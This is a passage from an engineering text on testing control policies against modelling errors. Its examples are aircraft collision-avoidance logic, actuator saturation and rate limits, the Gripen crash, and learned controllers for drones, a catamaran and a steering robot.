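provided that the aircraft reaches the target speed before it has climbed the full height. If it does not, the time is √(2d/a). The table uses d = 50 m and v = 5 m/s and ignores random disturbances.

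| Acceleration limit (m/s²) | Time to climb 50 m (s) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 44.7 |
| 0.1 | 31.6 |
| 0.25 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 15.0 |
| 0.75 | 13.3 |
| 1 (nominal) | 12.5 |
| 1.25 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 11.25 |

An aircraft needs at least 10 seconds to climb 50 m at 5 m/s, whatever its acceleration limit. Raising the limit can therefore shorten the climb by at most 2.5 seconds compared with the nominal case, but lowering it can lengthen the climb by any amount. At 0.05 m/s², the climb takes longer than the textbook problem's 40 seconds, so even the earliest possible advisory would come too late.

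The calculation also suggests that the curve should begin to rise at about 0.5 m/s², where an advisory that comes 15 seconds before the encounter leaves no time to spare, compared with 2.5 seconds at the nominal limit. The real curve bends gradually there, partly because of the random accelerations, which would displace the aircraft by about 45 m (one standard deviation) over 15 seconds if nothing counteracted them. They push some aircraft with weak acceleration clear of the other aircraft and some with strong acceleration toward it. An aircraft with weak acceleration is also slower to correct a push in the wrong direction, which adds to its risk.

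Engineers sometimes skip the sweep and measure only the slope at the nominal value. Here that would mislead them, because the slope steepens as the limit falls. At the nominal 1 m/s², the climb time changes by 2.5 seconds for each 1 m/s² of error in the limit. At 0.25 m/s², the slope is 16 times as steep. Extending the nominal slope down to 0.25 m/s² therefore gives a climb time of 14.4 seconds, when the true figure is 20 seconds.

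When the aircraft is stronger than the model assumes, the curve understates the performance lost to the error. The policy still times its advisories for an aircraft that accelerates at 1 m/s², so a stronger aircraft gains only a slightly larger safety margin. A policy planned for the stronger aircraft could wait longer before issuing an advisory, and some encounters would resolve themselves in the meantime. To measure that loss, the tester has to optimise a new policy at each value of the acceleration limit and compare it with the frozen one.

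### Which starting states carry the extra risk

Exact evaluation gives a collision probability for every starting state, which the tester can plot on a map with time left on one axis and relative altitude on the other. The textbook draws such maps for limits of 0.25, 1 and 1.25 m/s². Even at the nominal limit, the map has a region of near-certain collision where little time is left, because no aircraft with that limit could get clear. The important part of the map for a robustness test is therefore the part that changes with the limit.

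For two aircraft at the same altitude, the climb times in the table show roughly when the modelling error matters. With 12.5 to 20 seconds left, an aircraft that can accelerate at 1 m/s² still has time to climb clear, but one limited to 0.25 m/s² does not. The error therefore does more harm if the policy often waits until this period to issue its first advisory than if it nearly always acts earlier.

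The average over all starting states can hide such a region. Suppose 0.1% of encounters start in states where a perturbation raises the collision probability from 2% to 50%, while the probability for the rest stays at 0.1%. The average rises from 0.10% to 0.15%. A tester might accept this increase, even though the system now fails in half of the encounters that start in those states. The average can also stay the same when better results in common, easy encounters offset worse results in rare, difficult ones.

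The map also lets the tester vary the distribution of starting states, which is an assumption and often a doubtful one. The overall metric is the map averaged with the weights b(s), so the tester can try a different distribution by changing the weights, without evaluating the policy again. For example, if new radar data show that the dangerous encounters make up 0.5% of the total instead of 0.1%, the average under the perturbation becomes 0.35%.

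### Varying the noise and the structure of the encounter model

The Lincoln Laboratory engineers published a fuller series of tests in 2011. They had optimised their logic for a simple head-on encounter. In that planning model, the pilot responds exactly 5 seconds after an advisory, and each aircraft's vertical acceleration varies at random with a standard deviation of 8 feet per second squared (ft/s²) whenever its pilot isn't following an advisory. The evaluation model added random horizontal accelerations. The logic could not represent these, so it estimated the time left by dividing the distance to the intruder by the closing speed. The engineers aimed the two aircraft at each other, so that without random accelerations or advisories every encounter would end in a near collision.

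They first kept the optimised logic fixed and varied the vertical noise in the evaluation model from 0 to 15 ft/s², simulating one million encounters at each noise level. They ran TCAS through the same encounters for comparison. With no noise, both systems issued an alert in every encounter and prevented every near collision. As the noise increased, both systems had more near collisions, and at first they alerted less often because some of the aircraft drifted apart on their own. The optimised logic alerted least often when the noise matched its planning value of 8 ft/s². It had significantly fewer near collisions than TCAS overall, whether its planning model overestimated or underestimated the noise.

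At zero noise, the planning model was wrong by 8 ft/s², and the logic still had a perfect record. At 15 ft/s², the model was wrong by 7, and the logic performed worse than when the noise matched. The size of the modelling error can't explain this. Noise makes the other aircraft harder to predict, so any system would do worse as it increases. Varying an assumption like this one changes both the mismatch between the models and the difficulty of the task, and a single curve cannot separate the two effects. Testing a second system in the same encounters helps, as TCAS did here. Comparing the logic with a policy optimised for each noise level would separate the effects more cleanly.

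The engineers then did the reverse, holding the evaluation noise at 8 ft/s² and varying the noise in the planning model from 0 to 15, with new logic optimised each time. This kept the difficulty of the task constant, so every change in the result came from the planning assumption. Logic planned for more noise alerted more often and allowed fewer near collisions. But near collisions were already close to their minimum when the planning noise matched the evaluation noise, so overestimating the noise added alerts and little safety.

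Both tests make the optimised logic look somewhat better than it is, because the planning and evaluation models describe vertical motion in the same way and differ only in the value of one parameter. To test the effect of a structural error, the engineers replaced the evaluation model with one built from nine months of radar data. It uses a network of 16 linked variables, such as airspeed and type of airspace, to set up each encounter, and a second network to make turn rates and vertical speeds change realistically over time.

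In one million of these encounters, TCAS had a near-collision probability of 0.0113 and alerted in 92.9% of cases. The optimised logic had a near-collision probability of 0.000875, about 13 times lower, and alerted in 93.2%. When the engineers made alerts ten times as costly in the optimisation, the logic alerted much less often than TCAS and still had fewer near collisions. (A version planned for several noise levels at once, using robust dynamic programming, did better still on safety.)

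This is stronger evidence than the noise sweep, because no setting of the noise would have turned the planning model into the radar-based one. The figure of 0.000875 partly reflects hindsight, since it is the lowest value among several versions of the logic, each planned for a different amount of noise, and a designer would have to choose a version before seeing the results. The radar-based model is still a model, and the engineers intended to test the logic on recorded encounters next. They expected this to be difficult because near collisions are rare in the records, partly because TCAS prevents them.

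Finally, the engineers mapped the near-collision probability over the states for noise levels of 0, 8 and 15 ft/s². As the noise increased, the dangerous region grew and its edges blurred. They took the gradual change across the whole map as a sign of robustness, since a fragile policy might have shown new pockets of high risk. The published maps cover only one slice of the states, in which both aircraft start in level flight with no advisory active, so they can't rule out such pockets elsewhere.

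### Exchanging one pilot model for another

Some assumptions have no natural scale along which to vary them. A tester who doubts the whole pilot model can write several alternative models, optimise a policy for each, and test every policy with every pilot model. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer did this with three pilot models, using half a million encounters generated from nine months of radar data.

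The deterministic pilot model always responds 5 seconds after a first advisory and 3 seconds after a later one. In the other two models, the delay is random. In each second after a first advisory, the pilot responds with probability 1/6. The average delay is still 5 seconds, but one pilot in six responds at once and about one in six takes 10 seconds or longer. Changing only the average delay would not have produced this variation.

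The two random models differ in what the pilot does between a change of advice and responding to it. If a climb advisory becomes a descend advisory, the pilot responds to the new one with probability 1/4 in each second. In the "linear" model, a pilot who has not yet responded follows no advisory. In the "quadratic" model, a pilot who was climbing keeps climbing, which is more dangerous. The models are named for how the number of pilot states grows with the number of advisories (the linear model has 13 states and the quadratic one has 49).

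The table gives near collisions per million encounters. The last column gives the share of encounters with an alert, which was the same with all three kinds of pilot.

| Logic | Deterministic pilot | Linear pilot | Quadratic pilot | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned for the deterministic pilot | 57.8 | 140 | 93.1 | 11.5% |
| Planned for the linear pilot | 58.6 | 71.9 | 64.5 | 12.9% |
| Planned for the quadratic pilot | 72.8 | 78.6 | 67.3 | 13.0% |
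| TCAS | 113 | 269 | 206 | 47.5% |

The logic planned for the deterministic pilot did well with that pilot, but its near-collision probability was 142% higher with the linear pilot and 61% higher with the quadratic one. The logic planned for the linear pilot did slightly better with the other two pilots than with its own, by 18% and 10%. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer conclude that logic planned with a random pilot is less sensitive to behaviour outside its model.

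Comparing results along a row again mixes the effect of a wrong pilot model with the difficulty of protecting each pilot. TCAS, which is the same in every test, had 138% more near collisions with the linear pilot than with the deterministic one, so the linear pilot is harder to protect. Comparing results down a column avoids this problem because the pilot stays the same. With the linear pilot, logic planned for the deterministic pilot had 95% more near collisions than logic planned for the linear one. With the deterministic pilot, the opposite mistake increased near collisions by about 1%. The gap was smaller for the quadratic model. Wrongly planning for the deterministic pilot increased near collisions by 38% with the quadratic pilot, and wrongly planning for the quadratic pilot increased them by 26% with the deterministic one. Wrongly assuming a deterministic pilot did more harm in both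 comparisons, but the opposite mistake was nearly harmless only for logic planned for the linear pilot.

With the deterministic pilot, even that logic alerted in 12.9% of encounters instead of 11.5%. It also reversed its advice about twice as often, in 60 encounters per 100,000 instead of 28. Both rates remain far below those for TCAS. Whether the protection is worth the extra alerts depends on how sure the designers are about the pilots, and the data on pilot compliance give little reason to be sure. The designers of ACAS X chose to treat pilots as unpredictable. According to Katz and colleagues, its planning model draws the pilot's delay from a geometric distribution, the same type as in the two random models here.

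Small differences in the table are weak evidence, because the standard error averaged about 10% of the estimate. If the estimates are independent, the 142% rise from 57.8 to 140 is more than five standard errors, but the gap between 57.8 and 58.6 is less than a tenth of one. With the deterministic pilot, the linear logic's 18% improvement is about 1.4 standard errors and the quadratic logic's 26% penalty is about 1.6, so either could well be due to chance. The standard error for near collisions may be larger than 10%, because the average also covers common events such as alerts, which are easier to estimate. At 20%, the 142% rise would still stand out at 2.7 standard errors, but the 61% rise would no longer be convincing.

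### A learned policy for drones of many shapes

The same procedure works on a neural network. The drone policy in *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* uses a description of how each motor's thrust accelerates and turns the drone, how quickly the motors respond, and how much thrust they produce. The researchers changed one class of the drone's physical parameters at a time without updating the description.

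Their metric was the share of drone designs that completed a test flight without crashing. In the main evaluation, the policy flew 1,024 randomly generated six-rotor designs along a looping path, ten times each, and succeeded with 85% of them. The sweep starts from that 85%, and c has to account for it. If the requirement were 95%, the policy would fail even without any perturbation.

Rough arithmetic suggests why the policy tolerated a wrong mass better than wrong motor positions and orientations. If the drone is 10% heavier than described, the policy's thrust commands produce about 0.9 m/s² less upward acceleration than they would at the described mass. The thrust still points the right way, and the policy can observe the drone sinking and correct for it. If a motor is tilted by an extra 10°, about 17% of its thrust acts in an unintended direction. Moving a motor 2 cm on a 14 cm arm changes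 its turning effect by about 14%. With either motor error, each correction pushes or turns the drone in a slightly wrong direction.

Moderate errors in the motors' response times also did little harm, although success dropped as those errors grew. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a version of the policy without the motor response times and thrust coefficients in its description of the drone. It succeeded just as often but followed the path a little less accurately. They suggest that the policy can partly infer these values from the drone's recent responses because its network has a memory. This may explain the tolerance, but a policy trained without a value may behave differently from one that receives a false value and relies on it.

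Averaging over designs hides where the failures occur, just as averaging over starting states does in the aircraft problem. The unperturbed policy succeeded every time on flat designs with upright motors. The failures occurred on the more unusual shapes, which were also harder to control for policies trained on a single design. A company that builds ordinary flat drones would learn more from a sweep over those alone.

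### Comparing assumptions with one another

Testers often want to know which assumption matters most, so that they can measure it better or redesign around it. The drone study varied mass in percent, response times in seconds, positions in metres and orientations in degrees. The slopes of these curves have different units, and there is no direct way to compare them. A common solution is to compare how far each assumption can move the metric within its own plausible range:

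Sᵢ = max |f(π; θᵢ) − f(π; θ₀)|, over the plausible values of θᵢ

Here θᵢ is the assumption under test, with all the others at their nominal values in θ₀. The ranking depends on the ranges as well as on the policy. For a drone with a fixed load, the mass can be measured to within about a percent on a kitchen scale, so the motor angles may well be the main concern. A delivery drone could carry a parcel that adds half its weight, and then mass might rank first even though each extra percent has little effect on the policy's performance.

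For collision avoidance, assumptions about the pilot seem to matter most. *Stochastic dynamic agent-based modelling for evaluation of ACAS and DAA systems* started from simulations with perfect sensors and standard pilots, then used four sets of 50,000 encounters to estimate how much sensor errors and variable pilots added to the near-collision probability. Variable pilots usually contributed most, and sensor errors mostly least. The choice of pilot model also mattered far more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa.

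An assumption that ranks low can still matter, because its effect may depend on another assumption. In one of the study's encounters, both aircraft had ACAS Xa and only one pilot followed the advisories. With perfect sensors, the system advised that pilot to keep descending, then reversed the advisory to a climb after 5 seconds, and the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart. With ordinary sensor errors, some runs followed the same sequence. In others, the system advised the pilot to descend faster, and the encounter ended in a near collision. A sweep that varied only the pilots' responses, with the sensors left at their nominal accuracy, would have recorded this encounter as a wide miss.

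## Testing actuator limits

An actuator is the part of a machine that carries out the policy's commands, such as a motor or the hydraulic cylinder that moves an aircraft's control surface. Actuator limits need their own tests because a limit has no effect until the policy commands something beyond it. If the largest command in a run is 60% of a robot motor's maximum, lowering the maximum to 61% changes nothing, but lowering it to 50% might make the robot fall over. In the aircraft example, a weaker aircraft still climbed, but more slowly, so the collision probability rose gradually, whereas a machine that is unstable without control can fail much more abruptly.

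The tester should first record the largest command and the fastest change in command in the nominal runs. With the same random seeds, any limit above those values gives the same results as the nominal runs, so there is no need to test it. The tester also needs runs that reach the limit, with stronger disturbances, worse starting states or more sudden changes of target.

### Saturation

An actuator saturates when it reaches its largest output. A simple unstable system shows what can follow:

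dx/dt = 2x + u, with |u| ≤ 1

Here x is the distance from the desired state, for example how far a balancing robot leans, and u is the actuator's output. Without control, x doubles about every 0.35 seconds. If x is positive, the strongest possible correction is u = −1, which gives dx/dt = 2x − 1. This is negative only if x is below 0.5, so the system cannot recover from a larger x. If the actuator's true limit is 0.8, the boundary drops to 0.4.

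Suppose the system starts at 0.45 and the policy applies full correction. In the model, with a limit of 1,

x(t) = 0.5 − 0.05e²ᵗ

and x reaches zero after 1.15 seconds. On the real machine, with a limit of 0.8,

x(t) = 0.4 + 0.05e²ᵗ

and after the same 1.15 seconds x is 0.9 and still growing. No policy could recover from this start, because even the strongest correction is too weak. Retraining would not help, and the engineers would need a stronger actuator or a way to keep the machine out of such states.

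A sweep can easily miss this boundary. The table shows how long the policy u = −4x, clipped at the actuator's limit, takes to bring x from 0.3 to 0.05.

| Actuator limit | Time to reach 0.05 (s) |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.90 |
| 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 (nominal) | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 |
| 0.61 | 2.27 |
| 0.6 or less | Never |

A tester who stopped at 0.8 would see a delay of about an eighth of a second and might conclude that the limit hardly matters. The starting state matters just as much. From a start at 0.1, the policy recovers with any limit above 0.2, so a test that always starts close to the target would pass actuators far too weak. A steady disturbance also uses up part of the actuator's output. With a limit of 0.8 and a constant push of 0.2 away from the target, the boundary for recovery falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

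### Rate limits and delays

A rate limit is the fastest an actuator can change its output. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) notes that control designers often account for saturation but ignore rate limits.

Suppose the policy commands a sine wave of amplitude 1 at 5 radians per second. The command changes fastest as it passes through zero, at 5 units per second. If the actuator can move at only 2 units per second, it moves towards the command at that speed and reverses when it meets the command coming back, so its output becomes a triangle wave. Half a cycle lasts π/5, or 0.628 seconds. In that time the output travels 1.257 units from its lowest point to its highest, so its amplitude is about 0.63. The output peaks when the command has already fallen from 1 to 0.63, so it lags the command by about 51°, or 0.18 seconds.

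For a command of amplitude A and frequency ω and a rate limit R, the same reasoning gives

output amplitude = πR / (2ω)  and  lag = arccos( πR / (2ωA) )

These formulas hold when the command's peak rate, Aω, is more than about 1.86 times the limit. Below that, the actuator follows the command for part of each cycle. In the table, the frequency is fixed at 5 radians per second and the limit at 2 units per second, and the lag is measured from peak to peak.

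| Command amplitude | Output amplitude | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0° |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0° |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 33° |
| 1 | 0.63 | 51° |
| 2 | 0.63 | 72° |

At an amplitude of 0.55, the limit is harmless because the output falls behind in the middle of each swing but catches up by the peak. Increasing the amplitude by about a third, to 0.75, makes the limit serious, and the output lags by 33°. *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (National Academies Press) describes the same sudden onset in aircraft, where a slight increase in the pilot's commands can increase a control surface's lag from almost none to a large amount.

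Lag is dangerous in a feedback loop because a late correction can push in the wrong direction. According to Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at Saab, the control system of a modern unstable fighter typically has a phase margin of 45°, so the loop can take 45° of extra lag before it becomes unstable. A lag of 51° would exceed this margin. This comparison is rough, because the margin applies at one frequency and the rate limit also shrinks the output.

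A small-signal test, which uses commands too small to reach any limit, would show no lag in this actuator. Engineers met this problem in flight while testing an F-14 fighter's backup control system, which cut the maximum rate of the movable tail surface from 35° to 10° per second. They knew the slower tail could cause trouble, so they had the pilot approach a tanker aircraft in gradual steps. The F-14 handled well until it was about 5 feet from the refuelling basket. When the probe made contact, the F-14 pitched up so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90°.

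Recordings from a later test with a similar result showed that the pilot's commands tripled in size in the last seconds before contact. Until then he had been holding position relative to the tanker, but at the end he was aiming at the basket itself, which required precision of inches instead of feet. The engineers had reduced the distance in small steps, but the commands grew sharply at the last step.

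Unlike a rate limit, a pure delay holds back every command by the same time, whatever its size. The lag in radians is the frequency multiplied by the delay, so a delay of 0.1 seconds at 5 radians per second gives a lag of 29°. In the unstable system, the policy u = −4x fails if the delay exceeds 0.30 seconds, even when x starts almost at zero. Small-signal tests therefore work well for finding delays. If a log shows an unexplained lag, the tester can repeat the run with commands half as large. The lag would shrink or disappear if a rate limit caused it, but stay the same if a delay did.

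### Loss of effectiveness and integrator windup

An actuator that has lost effectiveness, for example because a propeller is damaged, delivers only a fraction of what the policy commands. The tester simulates this by multiplying the output by 1 − α, where α is the fraction lost. In the unstable system with u = −4x, a 30% loss lowers the maximum output from 1 to 0.7 and the recovery boundary from 0.5 to 0.35. With a 50% loss, the correction at best cancels the growth of x, so the system never returns to its target. The tester should apply the factor after the saturation limit, because otherwise a weakened motor could still reach full output if the policy commanded enough.

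Integrator windup affects controllers that add up past errors. The running total, called the integral, lets a small but persistent error eventually produce a large enough correction. If the actuator is already at its limit, the integral keeps growing even though the actuator can't push any harder. Suppose the actuator's limit is 1, the controller's command equals the integral of the error, and the error stays at 0.5 for 6 seconds, so the integral reaches 3. If the error then changes to −0.5, the integral takes 4 seconds to fall back to 1, and during that time the actuator pushes at full strength in the wrong direction.

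To test for windup, the tester can hold the target out of reach for 1, 2, 5 and 10 seconds before releasing it. If the overshoot grows with the holding time, windup is the likely cause. Many controllers contain anti-windup protection, which stops or reduces the integration during saturation. This protection is part of the frozen policy and needs testing too. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* warns that one such scheme may destabilise certain adaptive controllers, which adjust their own parameters during operation.

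Integrators can also add lag in other ways. In July 1994, a Boeing 777 on a test flight began to pitch up and down just after touchdown, and its elevators reached their rate limit. Boeing changed an integrator in the control software to remove a delay that appeared when the pilot reversed a large movement of the control column. It later reduced the integrator's gain at touchdown from 8 to 3. The first five test pilots had landed the aircraft without difficulty. The simulator had the same weakness, but it became obvious only when pilots tried to reach and hold an exact pitch angle on the runway. Such a demanding task is often the easiest way to make an actuator reach its limit.

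### Recognising each failure in the logs

Telling these failures apart requires logging the policy's command, the signal that reaches the actuator after any software limits, and the actuator's measured output.

| Failure | How to perturb the evaluation model | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Lower the maximum output, and start further from the target | The output stays flat at its limit while the error keeps growing |
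| Rate limit | Lower the maximum rate, and provoke larger and faster commands | The output moves in straight ramps, and its lag grows with the size of the command |
| Delay | Hold each command back for more time steps | The output copies the command after a constant time, and oscillations can grow from small errors |
| Loss of effectiveness | Multiply the output by a factor below 1 | The output is a constant fraction of the command, and the controller compensates with larger commands |
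| Integrator windup | Keep the target out of reach for longer, then release it | The output stays at its limit after the error has changed sign |

Many good controllers use full power for a moment, and the error then shrinks, so a flat or triangular output isn't a failure in itself. The tester should record the share of time each actuator spends at a limit and whether the error grows or shrinks during that time.

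Records from a YF-22 prototype fighter that crashed onto a runway in April 1992 show this pattern clearly. During the final pitch oscillations, the horizontal tail's position formed a triangle wave. The tail could move at up to 60° per second, and each oscillation lasted about 1.5 seconds. At that speed, the tail would travel about 22° in a quarter of a cycle, close to the recorded maximum of about 20°.

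### The loss of a JAS 39 Gripen

On 8 August 1993, a JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed in central Stockholm during a flying display. The Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, so its flight computer constantly moves the control surfaces to keep it steady. The pilot's commands move the same surfaces. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation authority, Statens haverikommission, reconstructs the flight from the onboard recorders.

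The pilot was coming out of a slow left turn at a height of 270 m. He moved the stick right to level the wings, briefly reaching full deflection, and the aircraft rolled about 20° too far. He corrected left and forward, and the control surfaces began to move at their maximum rate. From then on, the aircraft's response fell further and further behind the stick. The aircraft rolled past level again, to a bank of about 35°, and its nose dropped 7° below the horizon.

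The pilot pulled back hard just as the stabilising system, because of the delays, was moving the surfaces in the same direction, and the nose rose faster than the surfaces could stop it. According to the National Academies Press account, the effective delay between the stick and the aircraft's pitch acceleration had risen from less than 0.1 seconds to about 0.8. The aircraft stalled and became uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after the pilot had begun to level the wings. He ejected unhurt. About 15 people reported injuries, most minor, but a woman with burns spent about three weeks in hospital.

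Statens haverikommission concluded that the control system let the pilot command more than the control surfaces could deliver in time. The pilot had exceeded the display's limit on the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, but later simulations showed that the aircraft could stall in similar manoeuvres well below that limit. A cockpit warning for rate limiting appeared only after the pilot lost control. The designers had delayed all such warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, without checking how the delay affected each one.

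The developers already knew that a pilot could make the aircraft stall, but they judged the margin sufficient because they assumed no pilot would steer that way. The investigators thought this judgement was reasonable, but also that the known effects of rate limits should have led to a deeper analysis. The assumption was about the size and speed of the pilot's commands, which a tester could have varied like any other parameter.

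Saab studied rate limiting in simulated landings by raising the turbulence until the control surfaces reached their maximum rate. Once the four wing surfaces spent on average more than about 2% of the task at that limit, pilots could keep control only with very great effort. Even a small share of time at a rate limit can therefore be a warning sign.

The problem also looked milder in the simulator than it was in flight. In landings with similar turbulence, the average stick activity of three test pilots was 14, 24 and 11 in flight but 10, 7 and 2 in the simulator. The investigators attributed the difference to the simulator's simple visual display, its lack of motion and the lower stress. Pilots who move the stick less reach the rate limit less often, so a tester who relies on simulator sessions should also replay commands recorded in flight, or enlarge the commands recorded in the simulator.

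A log may show an actuator reaching its rate limit during an oscillation that something else started. Mitchell, Kish and Seo, in *A flight investigation of pilot-induced oscillation due to rate limiting*, point out that many aircraft in pilot-induced oscillations with rate limiting seem to have been prone to oscillation before their actuators reached the limit. In simulation, the tester can repeat the event without the rate limit. If the oscillation still grows, the controller has another fault, such as too much delay. *Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs* (2017) compares models of the X-15 research aircraft with no actuator rate limit and with a limit of 15° per second.

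### A vessel with an undocumented rate limiter

The Gripen's designers knew its actuator limits, but in other machines the limit may be in a component whose software the engineers can't inspect. Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, found such a limit in a 1.35 m catamaran that collects floating waste. It steers with two thrusters, one on each hull. Their policy, a small neural network trained in simulation, commands each thruster between −1 (full reverse) and +1 (full forward).

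The commands pass through a microcontroller with proprietary software. The researchers recorded the signals it sent to the motors and found that it limits how fast the commands can change. A full reversal takes up to 2 seconds. They note that this limit would have been hard to infer from the vessel's motion alone, because a heavy hull also responds slowly. They then added the limiter to their simulations and trained one extra policy without it to measure how much the omission mattered.

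The tests covered 14 conditions, including a nominal one. In each, the vessel tried to reach 15 goals, set at distances of 3, 6 and 9 m and at five bearings within 30° of straight ahead. This gave 210 simulated trials and 210 matching trials on the water. The simulated trials used Gazebo, a simulator with different physics code from the one used in training. In both sets, software generated the goal positions that a camera would have provided, so differences in image recognition could not affect the comparison. A trial succeeded if the vessel came within 0.15 m of the goal on its first approach.

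Each cell in the table gives the simulated average, then the field average. Excess rotation is the turning beyond what the vessel needed to face the goal. Effort is the total thruster command per metre of straight-line distance.

| Condition | Excess rotation (rad) | Effort | Final distance (m) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.21 / 0.18 | 33 / 33 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 1 / 1 |
| Position estimate delayed by 0.1 s | 0.31 / 0.21 | 31 / 33 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 1 / 1 |
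| Policy trained without the rate limiter | 2.22 / 2.15 | 59 / 64 | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.93 / 0.73 |
| The same policy with the 0.1 s delay | 2.31 / 2.06 | 60 / 64 | 0.12 / 0.15 | 0.67 / 0.60 |
| Right thruster loses 10% | 0.19 / 0.22 | 35 / 35 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 1 / 1 |
| Right thruster loses 30% | 0.21 / 0.23 | 41 / 40 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 1 / 1 |
| Right thruster loses 50% | 0.31 / 0.32 | 52 / 53 | 0.03 / 0.08 | 1 / 0.93 |
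| Payload 10 cm off centre | 0.25 / 0.28 | 36 / 41 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 1 / 1 |
| Payload 20 cm off centre | 0.34 / 0.25 | 39 / 42 | 0.04 / 0.05 | 1 / 1 |
| Image noise of 5 pixels | 0.28 / 0.20 | 33 / 34 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 1 / 1 |
| Image noise of 25 pixels | 0.38 / 0.29 | 33 / 35 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 1 / 1 |
| Image noise of 50 pixels | 0.50 / 0.36 | 33 / 34 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 1 / 1 |
| Moderate combination | 0.33 / 0.33 | 39 / 46 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 1 / 1 |
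| Strong combination | 1.04 / 0.63 | 57 / 55 | 0.04 / 0.07 | 1 / 1 |

The moderate test combined the 10% thrust loss, the 10 cm payload offset and the 5-pixel noise. The strong test combined the 30% loss, the 20 cm offset and the 50-pixel noise. Batista and colleagues describe the middle thrust loss as 30% but label it 20% in their results table. The correct figure is probably 30%, since their discussion also uses it. The vessel reached all 15 goals at this thrust loss, whichever figure is right.

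The policy trained without the limiter had more than ten times the excess rotation of the nominal case and used nearly twice the effort. It had trained with thrusters that could reverse instantly, but on the real vessel a thruster was still changing direction when the policy issued its next correction, and the vessel swung from side to side. If the limiter allows a steady change of 1 unit per second, the triangle-wave formulas apply to any full-power oscillation with a period shorter than about 3.4 seconds.

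In this condition, the planning model wrongly omitted the limiter, but Gazebo, the evaluation model, included it. The simulated tests therefore exposed the fault before anyone had to try the policy on the water. If the researchers had left the limiter out of both simulators, the policy would probably have passed every simulated test. The usefulness of an independent evaluation model therefore depends on whether someone has measured the actuator.

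In simulation, the faulty policy reached 14 of the 15 goals, so a tester who looked only at success might have accepted it. Excess rotation, however, rose unmistakably, from 0.21 to 2.22 radians. On the water, the policy reached 11 goals, three fewer than in simulation, and chance could easily explain that difference.

Losing half the thrust on one side did far less harm than leaving out the limiter, even though training had covered losses of only up to 10%. The vessel used about 60% more effort but reached every goal in simulation and all but one on the water. In the missed trial, the right thruster's logged command was stuck at −1. The weakened thruster could not pull backwards hard enough for a sharp clockwise turn, so the vessel passed the goal, turned around and reached it on a later approach.

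Heavy image noise had even less effect. The researchers had seen detection errors of up to 10 pixels in the field. When they raised this to 50 pixels in simulation, the vessel still reached every goal, finishing 0.04 m away on average. A given pixel error matters less as the vessel approaches because it corresponds to a smaller distance on the water. The simulated camera also drew a new error twice a second, so successive errors partly cancelled out. The limiter, by contrast, slowed every large change in thrust until the vessel reached the goal.

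In most conditions, the simulated and field results differed by 0.02 m or less in average final distance and by 0.05 seconds or less in time per metre. Effort differed most with the moderate combination (7.0), the missing limiter (5.8) and the payload 10 cm off centre (5.4). Two of these conditions involve the payload, and the researchers suggest that the simulated drag and balance did not fully match those of the loaded vessel.

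These gaps may be understated. Batista and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as the average absolute difference between matched trials, but the gaps in their table equal the differences between the simulated and real averages. If the simulated vessel turned 1 radian more than the real one on one goal and 1 radian less on another, the errors would cancel and the table would show no gap. The 0.07-radian gap for the missing limiter therefore shows that Gazebo predicted the average rotation well, but not that it predicted individual trials.

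### Acceleration limits in a four-wheel-steering robot

*DRL-Based Pose Control for Double-Ackermann Robots Under Actuation Uncertainties* (Zaim, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect on success. The robot weighs about 100 kg and steers its front and rear wheels in opposite directions. It can't move sideways or turn on the spot, so reaching an exact position and heading often takes several manoeuvres.

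The researchers trained three policies in PyBullet, a fast simulator that normally carries out wheel commands almost instantly. They then tested the policies in Gazebo with the manufacturer's motor controllers, which produce acceleration limits, delays and tracking errors. The first policy was trained with PyBullet's near-instant response, the second with limits on steering acceleration, and the third with the same limits but with commands updated 20 times a second instead of 40. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended within 15 or 10 cm of the target, with a heading error below 10°.

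| Training model | PyBullet, 15 cm | PyBullet, 10 cm | Gazebo, 15 cm | Gazebo, 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration limits | 100 | 98 | 45 | 25 |
| With acceleration limits | 96 | 78 | 92 | 69 |
| With limits, at 20 updates a second | 94 | 69 | 74 | 47 |

The policy with the best score in PyBullet was the worst in Gazebo. Tightening the tolerance from 15 to 10 cm lowered its success rate by 2 percentage points in PyBullet, where the robot responds at once, but by 20 points in Gazebo. Adding the acceleration limits to training more than doubled its success rate in Gazebo at both tolerances.

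Zaim and colleagues conclude that a lower update rate does less harm than a missing acceleration limit. The lower rate still reduced success in Gazebo by 18 and 22 points, so it needs a separate test.

The 92% success rate probably somewhat overestimates performance elsewhere, because the researchers chose which effects to add to the training model by observing Gazebo, then used Gazebo to judge the result. The second policy also ran on the real robot without further tuning, but they report no success rate there.

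## Varying many parameters together and deciding how many runs are enough

Two modelling errors that are harmless separately can make a policy fail when they occur together. In the unstable system from the actuator tests, dx/dt = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1, x moves away from the target at a rate of 0.8 when x = 0.4 and there is no control input. The actuator can push back at up to 1, so the policy recovers. An actuator that is 15% weaker can still push back at 0.85, which is enough. If the growth rate is 15% higher instead, the outward push is 0.92, and the full-strength actuator still overcomes it. With both errors, the outward push is 0.92 but the actuator can push back at only 0.85, so x keeps growing whatever the policy commands.

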